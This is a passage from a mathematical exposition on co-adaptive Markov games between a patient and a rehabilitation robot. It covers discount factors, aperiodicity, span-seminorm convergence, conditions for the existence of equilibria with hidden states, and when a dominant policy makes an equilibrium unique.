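| 0.75 | 0.728 to 0.841 | 0.674 to 0.825 | 0.027 |
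| 0.95 | 3.904 to 4.038 | 3.797 to 3.953 | 0.085 |
| 0.998 | 99.279 to 99.408 | 97.516 to 97.673 | 1.744 |

The ranges still overlap at γ = 0.95, since B from its best state is worth more than A from its worst, but they are far apart at γ = 0.998. They stop overlapping at about γ = 0.97, based on interpolation between the two rows.

In Su and colleagues' results, the spread in value across states is between 0.11 and 0.16 at every discount factor, and for both pairs it is slightly larger at 0.998 than at 0.5. These numbers don't support their description of the values of different states coming as close together as desired. The gap between the pairs, however, does change. The formula with g and h explains both facts, because the spread comes from h, which does not grow, while the gap is roughly the difference in g divided by 1 − γ. The two averages are about 0.1987 and 0.1952 per step, and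 their difference of 0.0035 gives a gap of about 0.07 at γ = 0.95 and 1.75 at γ = 0.998.

The method may never separate two pairs with the same long-run average, and it needs a discount factor very close to 1 to separate pairs whose averages are close. For example, if the averages differed by 0.0001 and the spread were 0.15, γ would have to exceed about 0.9993. Raising the discount factor also changes the problem, because a policy with good early rewards may be best at 0.9 but worse at 0.998 than one whose rewards come later.

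The usual comparison is state by state, and the ranges can overlap. In the printed table, A is ahead of B in every row at every discount factor, including 0.5. If the rows are states, A is better at all of these discount factors. But every column is in ascending order, so the rows may be ranks instead.

### Why aperiodicity matters for a game made of parts

The co-adaptive game builds its joint chain from smaller ones, and aperiodicity matters because irreducible chains can combine into a reducible one. Suppose there is no shared state, and each agent's private state flips between 0 and 1 at every step. Each agent's chain is irreducible, since each state leads to the other. But the joint chain only alternates between (0,0) and (1,1), or between (0,1) and (1,0), depending on where it starts. No path connects these two pairs, so the joint chain is reducible.

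The starting state now affects the average reward. Let each private reward be 3 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, with the common reward their product, as in the model. A pair that starts matched alternates between rewards of 9 and 1, for an average of 5. A pair that starts mismatched earns 3 at every step. The discounted values are still finite and unique, and at γ = 0.9 they are 52.1 from (0,0), 47.9 from (1,1) and 30 from either mismatched state. At γ = 0.998 they are about 2,500 from the matched states and 1,500 from the mismatched ones, so the starting state still matters, even in relative terms.

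Graph theorists have worked out when such a split occurs. *On the diameter of the Kronecker product graph* (2012) restates Weichsel's result for undirected graphs: the product of two connected graphs is connected exactly when at least one of them contains a cycle of odd length. For directed graphs, which match Markov chains more closely, *On k-th unitary Cayley graphs over finite commutative rings* (2026) states that the product is strongly connected only if every factor is and the periods have no common divisor above 1. Chains with periods 2 and 3 therefore combine into one connected chain, while two chains with period 2 do not. If all the factors are aperiodic, every period is 1 and the split does not occur.

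This agrees with a lemma of Guo and colleagues that the Kronecker product of three transition matrices is irreducible and aperiodic exactly when each of the three is. But the lemma covers only a fixed pair of actions. When a policy varies the action from state to state, the chain can be periodic even if the matrix for each action is aperiodic.

Suppose each agent has a private state that is either 0 or 1. Under action 0, the state always moves from 0 to 1, and from 1 it moves to either state with equal probability. Under action 1, it moves from 0 to either state with equal probability, and from 1 it always moves to 0. Each action on its own gives an irreducible, aperiodic chain. But a policy that chooses action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1 flips the state at every step. If both agents follow this policy, the joint chain splits as before.

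Guo and colleagues assume only that the matrices of the separate parts are irreducible and aperiodic, so their claim about the average reward does not hold for every pair of policies. Su and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming this of the joint matrix. The problem also cannot arise when all transition probabilities are positive, as in the game that Su and colleagues print in full, because every state can then lead to every other in one step under any policies.

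### How quickly differences between states disappear

Discounting guarantees convergence at the rate γ, which is slow when γ is close to 1. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes up to 135 sweeps at γ = 0.95 and 3,451 at 0.998. In practice, an agent can often choose well much sooner. Adding the same constant c to every state's value raises every action's score by γc, so the greedy choice stays the same. Only errors in the differences between state values can change that choice. Morton and Wecker (1977), in *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes*, accordingly link the speed of policy convergence to these relative values rather than total values.

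The span of a list x measures such differences as the gap between its largest and smallest entries, sp(x) = max(x) − min(x). It is a seminorm rather than a norm because it is 0 for every constant list, not only the list of zeros. This is useful at γ = 1, where a sweep leaves a constant error unchanged. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that the average-reward map does not contract in any norm but can contract in a seminorm.

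Take a matrix from the numerical example of Su and colleagues, which describes the patient's private state under action 0:

| From | to 0 | to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.271 |
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.048 |

If the two states have errors x and y, one undiscounted step turns them into 0.729x + 0.271y and 0.952x + 0.048y. The difference between these is −0.223(x − y), so each step reverses the sign of the difference and shrinks it to 0.223 of its size. With γ = 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.2. If the errors start at 10 and 0, the evaluation map changes them as follows.

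| Sweep | Error in state 0 | Error in state 1 | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.56 | 8.57 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 5.99 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 5.66 | 5.74 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 5.11 | 5.09 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 0.003 |

After five sweeps both values are still wrong by 4.6, but they are wrong by almost exactly the same amount.

For a matrix of any size, the one-step rate depends on how much its rows overlap. *Solving irreducible stochastic mean-payoff games and entropy games by relative Krasnoselskii-Mann iteration* (Akian and Naepels, 2023) gives the exact formula. The overlap of two rows is the sum, over all columns, of the smaller of their two entries, and the rate is 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two rows. In the patient's matrix the overlap is 0.729 + 0.048 = 0.777, so the rate is again 0.223. The rows of a flipping chain do not overlap, so its rate is 1 and undiscounted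 differences never shrink.

When the agents also choose actions, the overlap has to hold across actions as well as states. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), on games with very many agents, uses such a condition, called minorization. Under this condition, the probability of moving to each state y is at least ν(y), whatever the current state and action. If these lower bounds sum to ε, then a share ε of the next state's distribution is the same everywhere and cancels out of any difference, so the optimality map shrinks the span to at most 1 − ε times its size.

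The full eight-state game of Su and colleagues meets this condition. Its ε is about 0.086, found by multiplying the smallest entries of its three matrices for each pair of actions and then taking the lowest result for each next state. All three maps therefore shrink the span to at most 0.914 of its previous size per sweep, even at γ = 1. At γ = 0.998, reducing the differences between states a thousandfold takes at most 76 sweeps, compared with up to 3,451 for the values themselves.

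This also suggests an algorithm for average rewards, called relative value iteration. After each sweep, it subtracts the value of one reference state from all the values, which keeps them bounded and leaves their differences unchanged. Without the subtraction, the change in each value from one sweep to the next converges to the best average reward.

### Contraction rates for chains that mix slowly

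Many chains have no overlap after one step but some after several. Mustafin, Olshevsky and Paschalidis (2024), in *On Value Iteration Convergence in Connected MDPs*, studied value iteration for a single agent whose optimal policy is unique and produces an irreducible, aperiodic chain. If e is the list of errors and n the number of states, they proved that

sp(e after N sweeps) ≤ γᴺ · τ · sp(e at the start),

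where τ is below 1 and N is at most n² − 2n + 2. The factor γᴺ comes from discounting and τ comes from mixing, so the formula separates the two contributions. By sweep N, every initial error has had some influence on every state, which pulls all the errors towards a common average.

Uniqueness matters in the proof because value iteration may use suboptimal actions, and the optimal chain's mixing then does not apply directly. But if every other action is worse by at least a fixed margin, choosing one lowers the new error by at least a certain amount, which has a similar effect to mixing in some of the optimal chain. The theorem does not cover games with two equally good joint policies, which are common when agents share a reward.

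*Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) extends the result from irreducible to unichain optimal policies, with n² sweeps in place of N. Both papers also cover γ = 1, where only mixing shrinks the span. Their example has nine states in three groups, with a reward per step of 1 in "heaven", 0 in "purgatory" and −1 in "hell". The chain moves at random between the groups. For values of γ from 0.8 to 0.999, the span shrinks geometrically at a rate clearly below 1.

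An earlier lower bound by Lee and Ryu had suggested that convergence at γ = 1 could be at best sublinear, with the error falling in proportion to 1 over the number of sweeps. Mustafin and colleagues reconcile the two results by noting that the lower bound concerns the largest error, not the span, and covers fewer sweeps than there are states, when a reward may not yet have affected the value estimates at the far end of the chain. Federgruen (1979), in *Geometric convergence of value-iteration in multichain Markov decision problems*, had already shown that undiscounted value iteration converges geometrically whenever it converges.

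These general guarantees give weak numerical bounds. The factor τ is 1 − nδᴺ, where δ is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities. With eight states, N can be as high as 50, and if δ = 0.01, τ then differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁹⁹. Actual convergence is usually far quicker, and Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann describe their bound as conservative. The theorems establish that mixing helps, but a useful rate must be calculated from the specific game's matrices.

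Akian and Naepels obtained explicit rates for games. They call a game irreducible, or unichain, if every pair of deterministic policies produces a chain of that kind. Their method averages each sweep with the old guess, giving the old guess a weight θ. This has the same effect as letting the chain sometimes stay where it is, so it removes the need for aperiodicity. If p is the smallest positive probability of moving between two different states, they set θ = p/(1 + p). The span then shrinks over k sweeps to at most

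- 1 − θᵏ of its size in a unichain game, and
- 1 − nθᵏ in an irreducible game.

Here k is the number of steps after which any two starting states must have a possible destination in common or, in an irreducible game, after which every state can reach every other. k is at most n. The theorems concern zero-sum games, but they also cover the joint optimality map, because a planner's problem is a zero-sum game in which the opponent has only one action.

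In a single flipping chain, p = 1 and θ = 1/2, so the irreducible bound is 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0. One averaged sweep removes the difference between the two errors, whereas ordinary sweeps would swap the errors forever. For the patient's matrix, θ is about 0.213 and the bound is 0.57, although the true rate with averaging is only 0.04.

Averaging does not connect the two halves of the joint chain formed by the two flipping chains. It lets the joint state stay where it is, but matched pairs still stay matched and mismatched pairs stay mismatched. To connect the halves, each private state would need to be able to stay put independently of the other. That would be a different game, because if each private state stayed put half the time, the average reward would be 4 from every start, instead of 5 from some and 3 from others.

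## When an equilibrium exists

Whether a Markov game has an equilibrium depends on the agents' rewards and on how much of the state each agent sees. If both see the whole state, an equilibrium exists for any rewards, although it may need randomised policies. If they also share a reward, a deterministic equilibrium exists. If they share a reward but have private states, as in the co-adaptive game, an equilibrium exists for any given starting distribution, but there may be none that holds from every starting state.

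### Any rewards, with the whole state visible

Fink's *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (1964) proves that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium. For two agents, the proof maps each pair of policies to the set of best responses to it, and shows that some pair belongs to the set it is mapped to.

1. Take any pair x of randomised policies. With Agent 1's policy fixed, the one fixed point of Agent 0's optimality map gives the best values Agent 0 can reach. The same holds for Agent 1.
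2. Let B(x) be the set of all pairs (y₀, y₁) in which each policy reaches these best values, in every state, against the other agent's policy in x.
3. B(x) is never empty, because a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy. It is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is a member. A randomised policy is optimal exactly when it uses only top-scoring actions in each state, and a mixture of two such policies also uses only those.
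4. The best values change continuously with x. If a sequence of pairs approaches x, and best responses to those pairs approach y, then y is a best response to x.
5. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a map with these properties on a closed, bounded, convex set has a point x that lies in B(x). In that pair, each policy is a best response to the other.

Kakutani's theorem requires a convex set. Randomised policies form one, but deterministic policies are isolated points, so the theorem does not apply to them alone. In matching pennies, Agent 0's best response jumps from tails to heads as Agent 1's probability of heads passes 1/2. Both agents can be playing best responses only when this probability is exactly 1/2, which makes every policy a best response for Agent 0. The theorem does not determine the number of equilibria. In the matching game, the best-response map B has three fixed points,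 each of which is an equilibrium.

Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, adapted the proof to infinite action sets, such as all forces between 0 and 10 newtons. The action sets must be compact, and rewards and transition probabilities must vary continuously with the actions. Takahashi, like Shapley, used a stopping probability instead of discounting.

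Takahashi's map takes a guess v about future values and a pair of policies, and returns the best value each agent can achieve in a single step if the future values are v, along with the policies that achieve it. At a fixed point the one-step values equal v, so both agents' Bellman optimality equations hold and the pair of policies is an equilibrium from every state. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, describe this reduction to a one-shot game as the usual technique. They also stress that existence is much harder to prove when the state space is uncountable, as it is in the ankle-robot experiments.

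An equilibrium still exists when agents have limited memory, as long as they can see the state. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) proves this for agents that use the last K steps of play as well as the current state, for any finite K. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many such histories, so one can treat the recent history as part of the state.

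### A common reward, with the whole state visible

When the agents share a reward, the proof needs no fixed-point theorem for sets.

1. A planner who controls both agents faces a Markov decision process with actions (a₀, a₁), and so has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state.
2. Split each of the planner's actions into its two halves. Both agents see the state, so each can follow its own half as a policy.
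3. If one agent changes its policy, the new pair is another policy that the planner could have chosen. Its value is therefore no higher in any state.

The split pair is a deterministic Nash equilibrium from every starting state, and it is the best equilibrium. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that a deterministic equilibrium also exists in Markov potential games, a wider class that includes common-reward games.

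In the co-adaptive game, step 2 can fail because the planner's best choice of a₀ may depend on s₁, which Agent 0 cannot see. If some optimal joint policy does not use the hidden states, the agents can still split it and the proof holds. Otherwise, proving existence requires a different argument.

### A common reward, with part of the state hidden

For a fixed starting distribution, let V(i, j) be the expected value when Agent 0 plays its i-th deterministic policy and Agent 1 plays its j-th. Each agent has finitely many such policies, so the table of these values has a largest entry. That entry is also the largest in its row and column, so neither agent can gain by switching to another allowed policy. The corresponding pair of policies is therefore an equilibrium for this starting distribution.

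This argument works for any transition probabilities, any division of the state and any discount factor below 1. It does require a common reward, because two different rewards would give two tables, whose largest entries might be in different places.

An equilibrium for one starting distribution can fail for another. Consider a co-adaptive game where only Agent 1's private state s₁ has two values, 0 and 1, and it never changes. Both values are absorbing. Agent 0 always observes the same thing, so its only deterministic policies are "always 0" and "always 1". The rewards are:

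- Agent 1's private reward is 5 if a₁ = s₁ and 1 otherwise.
- The shared reward is 2 if the two actions match and 1 otherwise.
- Agent 0's private reward is always 1.

The common reward is the product of the three. Agent 1 should always choose a₁ = s₁, since this yields at least 5 and the alternative yields at most 2. Agent 0 then wants to match a state it cannot see. With γ = 0.9, its policies have these values:

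| Agent 0's policy | Start at s₁ = 0 | Start at s₁ = 1 | Start at 0 with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| Always 1 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 75 | 75 | 75 |

For the 70/30 start, "always 0" is Agent 0's policy in an equilibrium. From s₁ = 1, however, Agent 0 would double the value by switching policies. No policy is best from both states, so this game has no equilibrium that holds from every start, even with randomised policies.

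Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* gives a single-agent example of the same conflict, in which two states look alike but require opposite actions. Giving every state some starting probability helps when the whole state is visible, but not here, because Agent 0 has no best response that is optimal from all states at once.

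The example also shows that a remark in Fink's paper is too general, namely that the existence proof still works when policies are restricted to any closed convex set. Requiring an agent to act the same way in two states restricts its policies to such a set, but step 3 of the proof then fails because B(x) is empty if no allowed policy is best in both states. The remark does hold for restrictions that apply to each state separately, such as a minimum probability for every action.

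"Equilibrium" here means an equilibrium among memoryless policies. If Agent 0 could observe its reward and remember it, it would discover s₁ after one step. A wrong first guess would then reduce the value by only 5, to 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95.

### What irreducibility adds

Now let s₁ change from 0 to 1 with probability 0.01 per step and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.02, whatever the agents do. The chain is irreducible and spends two thirds of its time at 0.

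| Agent 0's policy | Value from s₁ = 0, γ = 0.9 | Value from s₁ = 1, γ = 0.9 | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 96.5 | 57.1 | 8.33 |
| Always 1 | 53.5 | 92.9 | 6.67 |

At γ = 0.9 the conflict remains, so irreducibility alone does not guarantee an equilibrium from every starting state. Under the long-run average reward the conflict disappears, because each pair of policies has the same average from every starting state. The pair with the largest average is therefore an equilibrium from all of them. This holds in any common-reward game where every pair of policies produces a unichain Markov chain, which is a weaker condition than irreducibility.

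Discounted values lead to the same choice once γ is high enough. In this example, "always 0" is better from both states when γ exceeds about 0.990. More generally, if a pair has a strictly higher average than every other pair in its row and column, it is an equilibrium from every starting state when γ is close enough to 1, because its higher average then outweighs the effect of the starting state.

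For this reason, Singh and colleagues prefer the average reward for problems with hidden states. They also prove that weighting each state's discounted value by the share of time the policy spends there, then adding the results, gives exactly the average reward divided by 1 − γ. For "always 0", the sum is 2/3 × 96.5 + 1/3 × 57.1, or about 83.3, which is 8.33/0.1.

Su and colleagues suggest using either the highest value over all starting states or the plain average over them as the single number V(i, j). The plain average is the value for a uniform starting distribution, so the table argument applies to it. The highest value is less suitable because, in the game with absorbing states, it is 100 for both of Agent 0's policies, although each loses half of that when the game starts in the wrong state.

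### Randomised memoryless policies

With hidden states, unlike in a fully visible Markov decision process, randomisation can improve on the best deterministic policy. Singh and colleagues describe two states that an agent cannot tell apart. In each, one action earns R and moves to the other state, while the other action earns −R and stays. The good action in one state is the bad one in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the possible values are:

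- at best −8 for a deterministic memoryless policy, which earns 1 once and then −1 forever
- 0 for choosing each action with probability 1/2
- at least 8 for alternating between the actions, which requires a memory of the last action
- 10 for an agent that sees the state.

The largest entry in the deterministic table may therefore no longer be an equilibrium once the agents can randomise, because one of them may gain by doing so. An equilibrium for a fixed starting distribution still exists under a common reward. The discounted value is a continuous function of the action probabilities, which form a closed and bounded set, so some pair of policies attains the maximum. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same argument in *Imperfect-Recall Games* to show that a single forgetful player always has an optimal strategy.

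Under the average reward, that continuity can fail without irreducibility. Suppose an agent cannot tell states X and Y apart. In X it earns nothing, and action 0 keeps it there while action 1 moves it to Y. It never leaves Y, where action 0 earns 1 and action 1 earns 0. If the agent chooses action 1 with probability p > 0, it eventually reaches Y and averages 1 − p. If p = 0, it stays in X and earns 0. The average can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal it, so no memoryless policy is optimal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an optimal memoryless policy does exist, with p about 0.24 and a value of about 5.2 from X. If every pair of deterministic policies induces a unichain Markov chain, the average reward is also continuous, and a best randomised pair exists.

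### Different rewards and hidden states

When rewards differ and agents forget or cannot see part of the state, there may be no equilibrium in policies that randomise separately at each decision. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gives a counterexample for finite games. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, prove that none exists in a variant of matching pennies, and this example also works as a discounted Markov game.

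At the first step, Agent 0 submits heads or tails. At the second, neither agent can see that choice. Agent 0 must repeat it, and Agent 1 chooses heads or tails. Agent 0 wins 1 if it repeats its first choice and Agent 1's choice matches. Otherwise, it loses 1 to Agent 1. Discounting only multiplies these payoffs by γ, so the following calculation leaves it out.

Suppose there is an equilibrium. If Agent 1 favours heads, Agent 0's only best response is to submit and confirm heads, and Agent 1 then prefers tails. The same reasoning rules out favouring tails, so Agent 1 must choose each side with probability 1/2. For that to be a best response, Agent 0 must be as likely to play heads at both steps as tails at both steps. If its probabilities of heads are p and q at the two steps, then pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives p + q = 1. Its choices then agree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most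 1/2. Agent 0's expected payoff is therefore at most −1/2. It would do better by always choosing heads, which gives 0, so no equilibrium exists.

Fink's proof fails because the set of best responses need not be convex. If Agent 1 plays heads and tails with equal probability, "heads twice" and "tails twice" are both best responses, but a policy that mixes them separately at each step often produces one head and one tail, which is not a best response.

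Fox and colleagues also cite a counterexample for infinite Markov games with memoryless policies. It concerns omega-regular games, where the outcome depends on conditions such as visiting a state infinitely often, so it does not conflict with Fink's theorem, which covers discounted rewards and a visible state.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is hard to decide whether a game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium, even an approximate one at high precision. *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (2024) lists the possible non-existence of equilibria as one of the main obstacles to solving stochastic games with partial information, even when memory has a known limit.

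There are several ways to recover existence, each at a price:

- An agent can randomise once, before play begins, and then keep to the deterministic policy it drew. Nash's theorem for finite games then gives an equilibrium for a fixed start. In the example, Agent 0 tosses one coin and uses the result twice. Tewolde and colleagues object that this amounts to a form of memory. In games where an agent meets the same observation repeatedly, Fox and colleagues show that randomising afresh each time can also beat every such draw, so the equilibrium may not survive that deviation.
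- Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, weaken the definition by treating a forgetful player as several selves. These "multiselves" equilibria always exist in finite games, but a player might still gain by changing several decisions together.
- Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, let agents use a finite window of recent information. If the influence of older information fades, an equilibrium of the shortened game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, and the possible gain from deviating shrinks to zero as the window grows.

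In the co-adaptive model, each agent sees every part of the state that its own actions directly change, so the model cannot represent the submit-and-confirm game. The counterexample therefore does not settle whether the patient and the robot could have no equilibrium if their rewards differed.

An equilibrium does exist in the special case where there is no shared state, the agents maximise their average rewards, and each private chain is irreducible and aperiodic under every policy. One can then describe a policy by its occupation measure, the share of time the agent spends in each combination of private state and action. The possible measures form a convex set, and each agent's average reward is linear in its own measure, so its best responses also form a convex set and Kakutani's theorem applies again. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau mention earlier work on games of this type, where the players'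 states move independently and only the payoffs connect them. The argument fails when the agents share a state, because each agent's actions then affect what the other observes.

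## When a dominant policy makes the equilibrium unique

For a given starting distribution, a common-reward game always has a deterministic equilibrium, because the largest entry in the value table is an equilibrium. The table may also contain inferior equilibria. Su and colleagues prove a bound on the number of equilibria and a condition under which there is only one.

Agent 0's policies are the rows of the value table and Agent 1's are the columns, so an entry V(i, j) is an equilibrium if it is the largest in both its row and its column.

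### A bound on the number of equilibria

If no two entries in the table are equal, the number of equilibria is at most the smaller of two counts (Lemma 2 in Su and colleagues). The first is the number of columns that contain the largest entry of at least one row. The second is the number of rows that contain the largest entry of at least one column.

1. An equilibrium is the largest entry in its row, so its column contains a mark from the first count.
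2. Two equilibria cannot share a column, because each would have to be the largest entry in it.
3. There are therefore at least as many marked columns as equilibria. The same argument with rows and columns exchanged covers the second count.

The printed proof gives only step 1 and calls the conclusion evident, but the bound does not follow without step 2.

A marked column is a policy of Agent 1 that is a best response to at least one policy of Agent 0. The lemma therefore implies that a game cannot have more deterministic equilibria than either agent has different best responses. In the matching game, each agent's best response is to copy the other, so each agent has two different best responses. The game has exactly two deterministic equilibria.

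### One dominant policy is enough

Suppose Agent 0 has a dominant policy m\*, one that is a best response to every policy of Agent 1. Row m\* of the table then contains the largest entry of every column. By Theorem 2, if the agents take turns adopting best responses, they reach the best equilibrium within two rounds, where a round is one turn for each agent. The same holds if Agent 1 has the dominant policy instead.

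In the proof, Agent 0 switches to m\* on its first turn, whatever Agent 1 is doing. Agent 1 then chooses the largest entry in row m\*. That entry is the largest in the table, because no entry exceeds the one in row m\* of its column. Neither agent can improve on it, so both stop.

If Agent 0 goes first, the agents reach the equilibrium in one round. If Agent 1 goes first, it responds to Agent 0's old policy, so the pair needs three turns. In the theorem, a turn is a complete switch to a best response, which may take an agent several steps of policy iteration to compute.

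Uniqueness follows from the lemma. If row m\* contains the largest entry of every column, only one row has a mark, so there is at most one equilibrium. Conversely, if only one row has a mark in a table without ties, that row must contain the largest entry of every column, which makes it a dominant policy. The lemma can therefore prove uniqueness only in games where one agent has a dominant policy.

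To check whether a candidate m\* is dominant, it is enough to test whether it is a best response to each of Agent 1's policies. In the example of Guo and colleagues, this takes 16 tests instead of a full table of 256 values. Disproving dominance can be even quicker, because Agent 0 has no dominant policy if its best responses to two of Agent 1's policies are unique and different.

### Starting states, ties and randomised policies

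Su and colleagues treat V(i, j) as independent of the starting state, on the grounds that γ is large. A table for one fixed starting distribution is exact at any γ, so both results hold without this assumption, but the unique equilibrium may depend on the distribution.

This happens in the earlier game where Agent 0 has to match a hidden state s₁ that never changes. Choosing a₁ = s₁ is Agent 1's dominant policy whenever both states have positive probability. If those probabilities are also unequal, the game therefore has a unique deterministic equilibrium, which depends on which state is more likely.

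The lemma and the theorem also assume that the table has no ties. As printed, the condition is |V(i, j) − V(i′, j′)| = ε > 0 for any two different pairs of policies. No table with three or more entries can satisfy this, because if a < b < c and neighbours differ by ε, then a and c differ by 2ε. The intended condition must be a gap of at least ε, which is how Su and colleagues word their earlier definition of a better policy.

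Some ties are harmless. The matching game has two entries of 0, but they are in different rows and columns, and neither is the largest in its row or column. The proof of the lemma needs only a single largest entry in each row and each column. Without that, a dominant policy may not rule out an inferior equilibrium, as in this table:

| | Agent 1's policy A | Agent 1's policy B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0's policy A** | 2 | 1 |
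| **Agent 0's policy B** | 0 | 1 |

Policy A is a best response for Agent 0 in both columns, though only by a tie in the second. If both agents play B, Agent 0 gains nothing by switching and Agent 1 would lose 1 by switching, so they are at an equilibrium with a value of 1, although 2 is available. Under the usual rule of keeping the current policy in a tie, they stay there.

The lemma applies only to deterministic equilibria. The matching game has a third equilibrium, in which both agents randomise, that does not appear in the game's value table.

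A dominant policy does exclude such equilibria if each agent randomises once, by drawing a deterministic policy before play starts. If m\* is strictly better than Agent 0's other policies in every column, it is also strictly better against any mixture of columns, so Agent 0 always draws m\* in equilibrium. Agent 1 then has only one best response.

This argument fails if an agent randomises afresh at every step. Consider a game with γ = 0.9 and one state in which the agents make choices:

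- If Agent 0 plays A and Agent 1 plays 0, both receive 1 and stay in the state.
- If Agent 0 plays A and Agent 1 plays 1, both receive 1 and the game ends.
- If Agent 0 plays B, the game ends with a reward of 9 if Agent 1 plays 0, and with nothing if Agent 1 plays 1.

Against "always 0", A is worth 10 and B is worth 9. Against "always 1", A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, so A is dominant in the table. But if Agent 1 tosses a coin at every step, A is worth only about 1.8, because the game soon ends, while B is worth 4.5. This game still has a unique equilibrium, because Agent 1 always prefers to play 0. However, a policy can be dominant against deterministic policies but not against randomised ones, so Theorem 2 does not settle whether a larger game has further equilibria in randomised policies.

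### Unique equilibria without a dominant policy

A dominant policy is sufficient for a unique deterministic equilibrium, but not necessary. In the following table each agent has three policies.

| | Agent 1's policy 1 | Agent 1's policy 2 | Agent 1's policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0's policy 1** | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| **Agent 0's policy 2** | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| **Agent 0's policy 3** | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The largest entries of the rows are 9, 8 and 6, which lie in two columns. The largest entries of the columns are 9, 7 and 5, which lie in two rows. Both counts are 2, so the lemma allows two equilibria, but only the 9 is the largest entry in both its row and its column.

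Neither agent has a dominant policy. Agent 0's first policy is best against Agent 1's first two policies, but against the third it earns 1, while Agent 0's second policy would earn 5. Similarly, Agent 1's first policy is best against Agent 0's first two policies, but against the third it earns 2, while Agent 1's second policy would earn 6.

Agents that take turns still reach the 9 from any start. For example, if Agent 1 begins with its third policy, Agent 0 responds with its second for a value of 5. Agent 1 then switches to its first policy for 8, and Agent 0 switches to its first for 9. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, prove that agents taking turns reach an equilibrium in every common-reward table without ties. Each switch strictly raises the common value, so the agents cannot return to an earlier pair of policies,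 and they stop only at an equilibrium. If there is only one deterministic equilibrium, they end there. A dominant policy also guarantees that they get there within two rounds.

In a table with two policies per agent and no ties, the equilibrium is unique exactly when one agent has a dominant policy. To see this, we can arrange the table with its largest entry, a, at the top left.

| | Agent 1's policy A | Agent 1's policy B |
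|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0's policy A** | a | b |
| **Agent 0's policy B** | c | d |

Neither b nor c can be an equilibrium, because each shares a row or column with a. That leaves d, which is a second equilibrium if it is larger than both b and c. If b is larger than d, the top row is better in both columns, so policy A is dominant for Agent 0. If c is larger than d, the left column is better in both rows, so policy A is dominant for Agent 1.

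Karelas and colleagues consider n by n common-reward tables whose entries are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. An entry is an equilibrium if it is the largest of the 2n − 1 entries in its row and column, which has probability 1/(2n − 1). The average number of equilibria is therefore n²/(2n − 1), or 4/3 in a 2 by 2 table. A 2 by 2 table has either one or two equilibria, so it has a unique equilibrium and a dominant policy with probability 2/3.

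A 3 by 3 table has 1.8 equilibria on average. Of the possible orderings of its nine entries, 30% give a unique equilibrium and about 19.5% give a dominant policy, so roughly a third of the unique equilibria occur without dominance.

Dominant policies become very rare as random tables get larger. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) studies games with separate random payoffs for the two players, and finds that it is rare for even one player to have a strictly dominant action. A 16 by 16 common-reward table with independent entries has a dominant policy only if the largest entries of all 16 columns fall in the same row, or the largest entries of all 16 rows fall in the same column. The probability of this is about 2 in 10¹⁸. Such a table has 8.3 equilibria on average.

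Yet Su and colleagues found a dominant policy in 150 of 1,000 randomly generated co-adaptive games. The entries in such a game's table depend heavily on one another. In the game they print in full, 48 probabilities and rewards determine all 256 entries, so a policy that does well against one partner tends to do well against others.

### Separate private tasks produce dominance

Dominance is easiest to explain when there is no shared state. Each agent then moves only its own private state, and its policy depends only on that state. Let g₀(i) be the long-run average of Agent 0's private reward under policy i, and g₁(j) the corresponding average for Agent 1. If the common reward is the sum of the private rewards, its average is

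g(i, j) = g₀(i) + g₁(j).

If the common reward is the product, as in the co-adaptive model, and the joint chain is irreducible and aperiodic, the average is

g(i, j) = g₀(i) × g₁(j).

The product formula holds because the two private states become statistically independent in the long run. Agent 0 then does best by maximising g₀(i), and Agent 1 by maximising g₁(j), whatever the other agent does. Without ties, each agent has a dominant policy.

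For example, suppose the patient's three policies have average rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the robot's two have average rewards of 0.4 and 0.7. If the payoff is the product of the two agents' averages, the patient's third policy earns 0.24 or 0.42, depending on the robot's policy, while the second earns 0.20 or 0.35. The robot's second policy is likewise better than its first against all three of the patient's. These comparisons assume positive rewards.

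Aperiodicity also matters, because in the earlier example where both private states flipped at every step, the average of the product depended on the starting state.

With discounting, a sum still separates into one term for each agent, but a product generally does not. The value is then

V(i, j) = Σ γᵗ · u₀(i, t) · u₁(j, t), where the sum runs over all steps t

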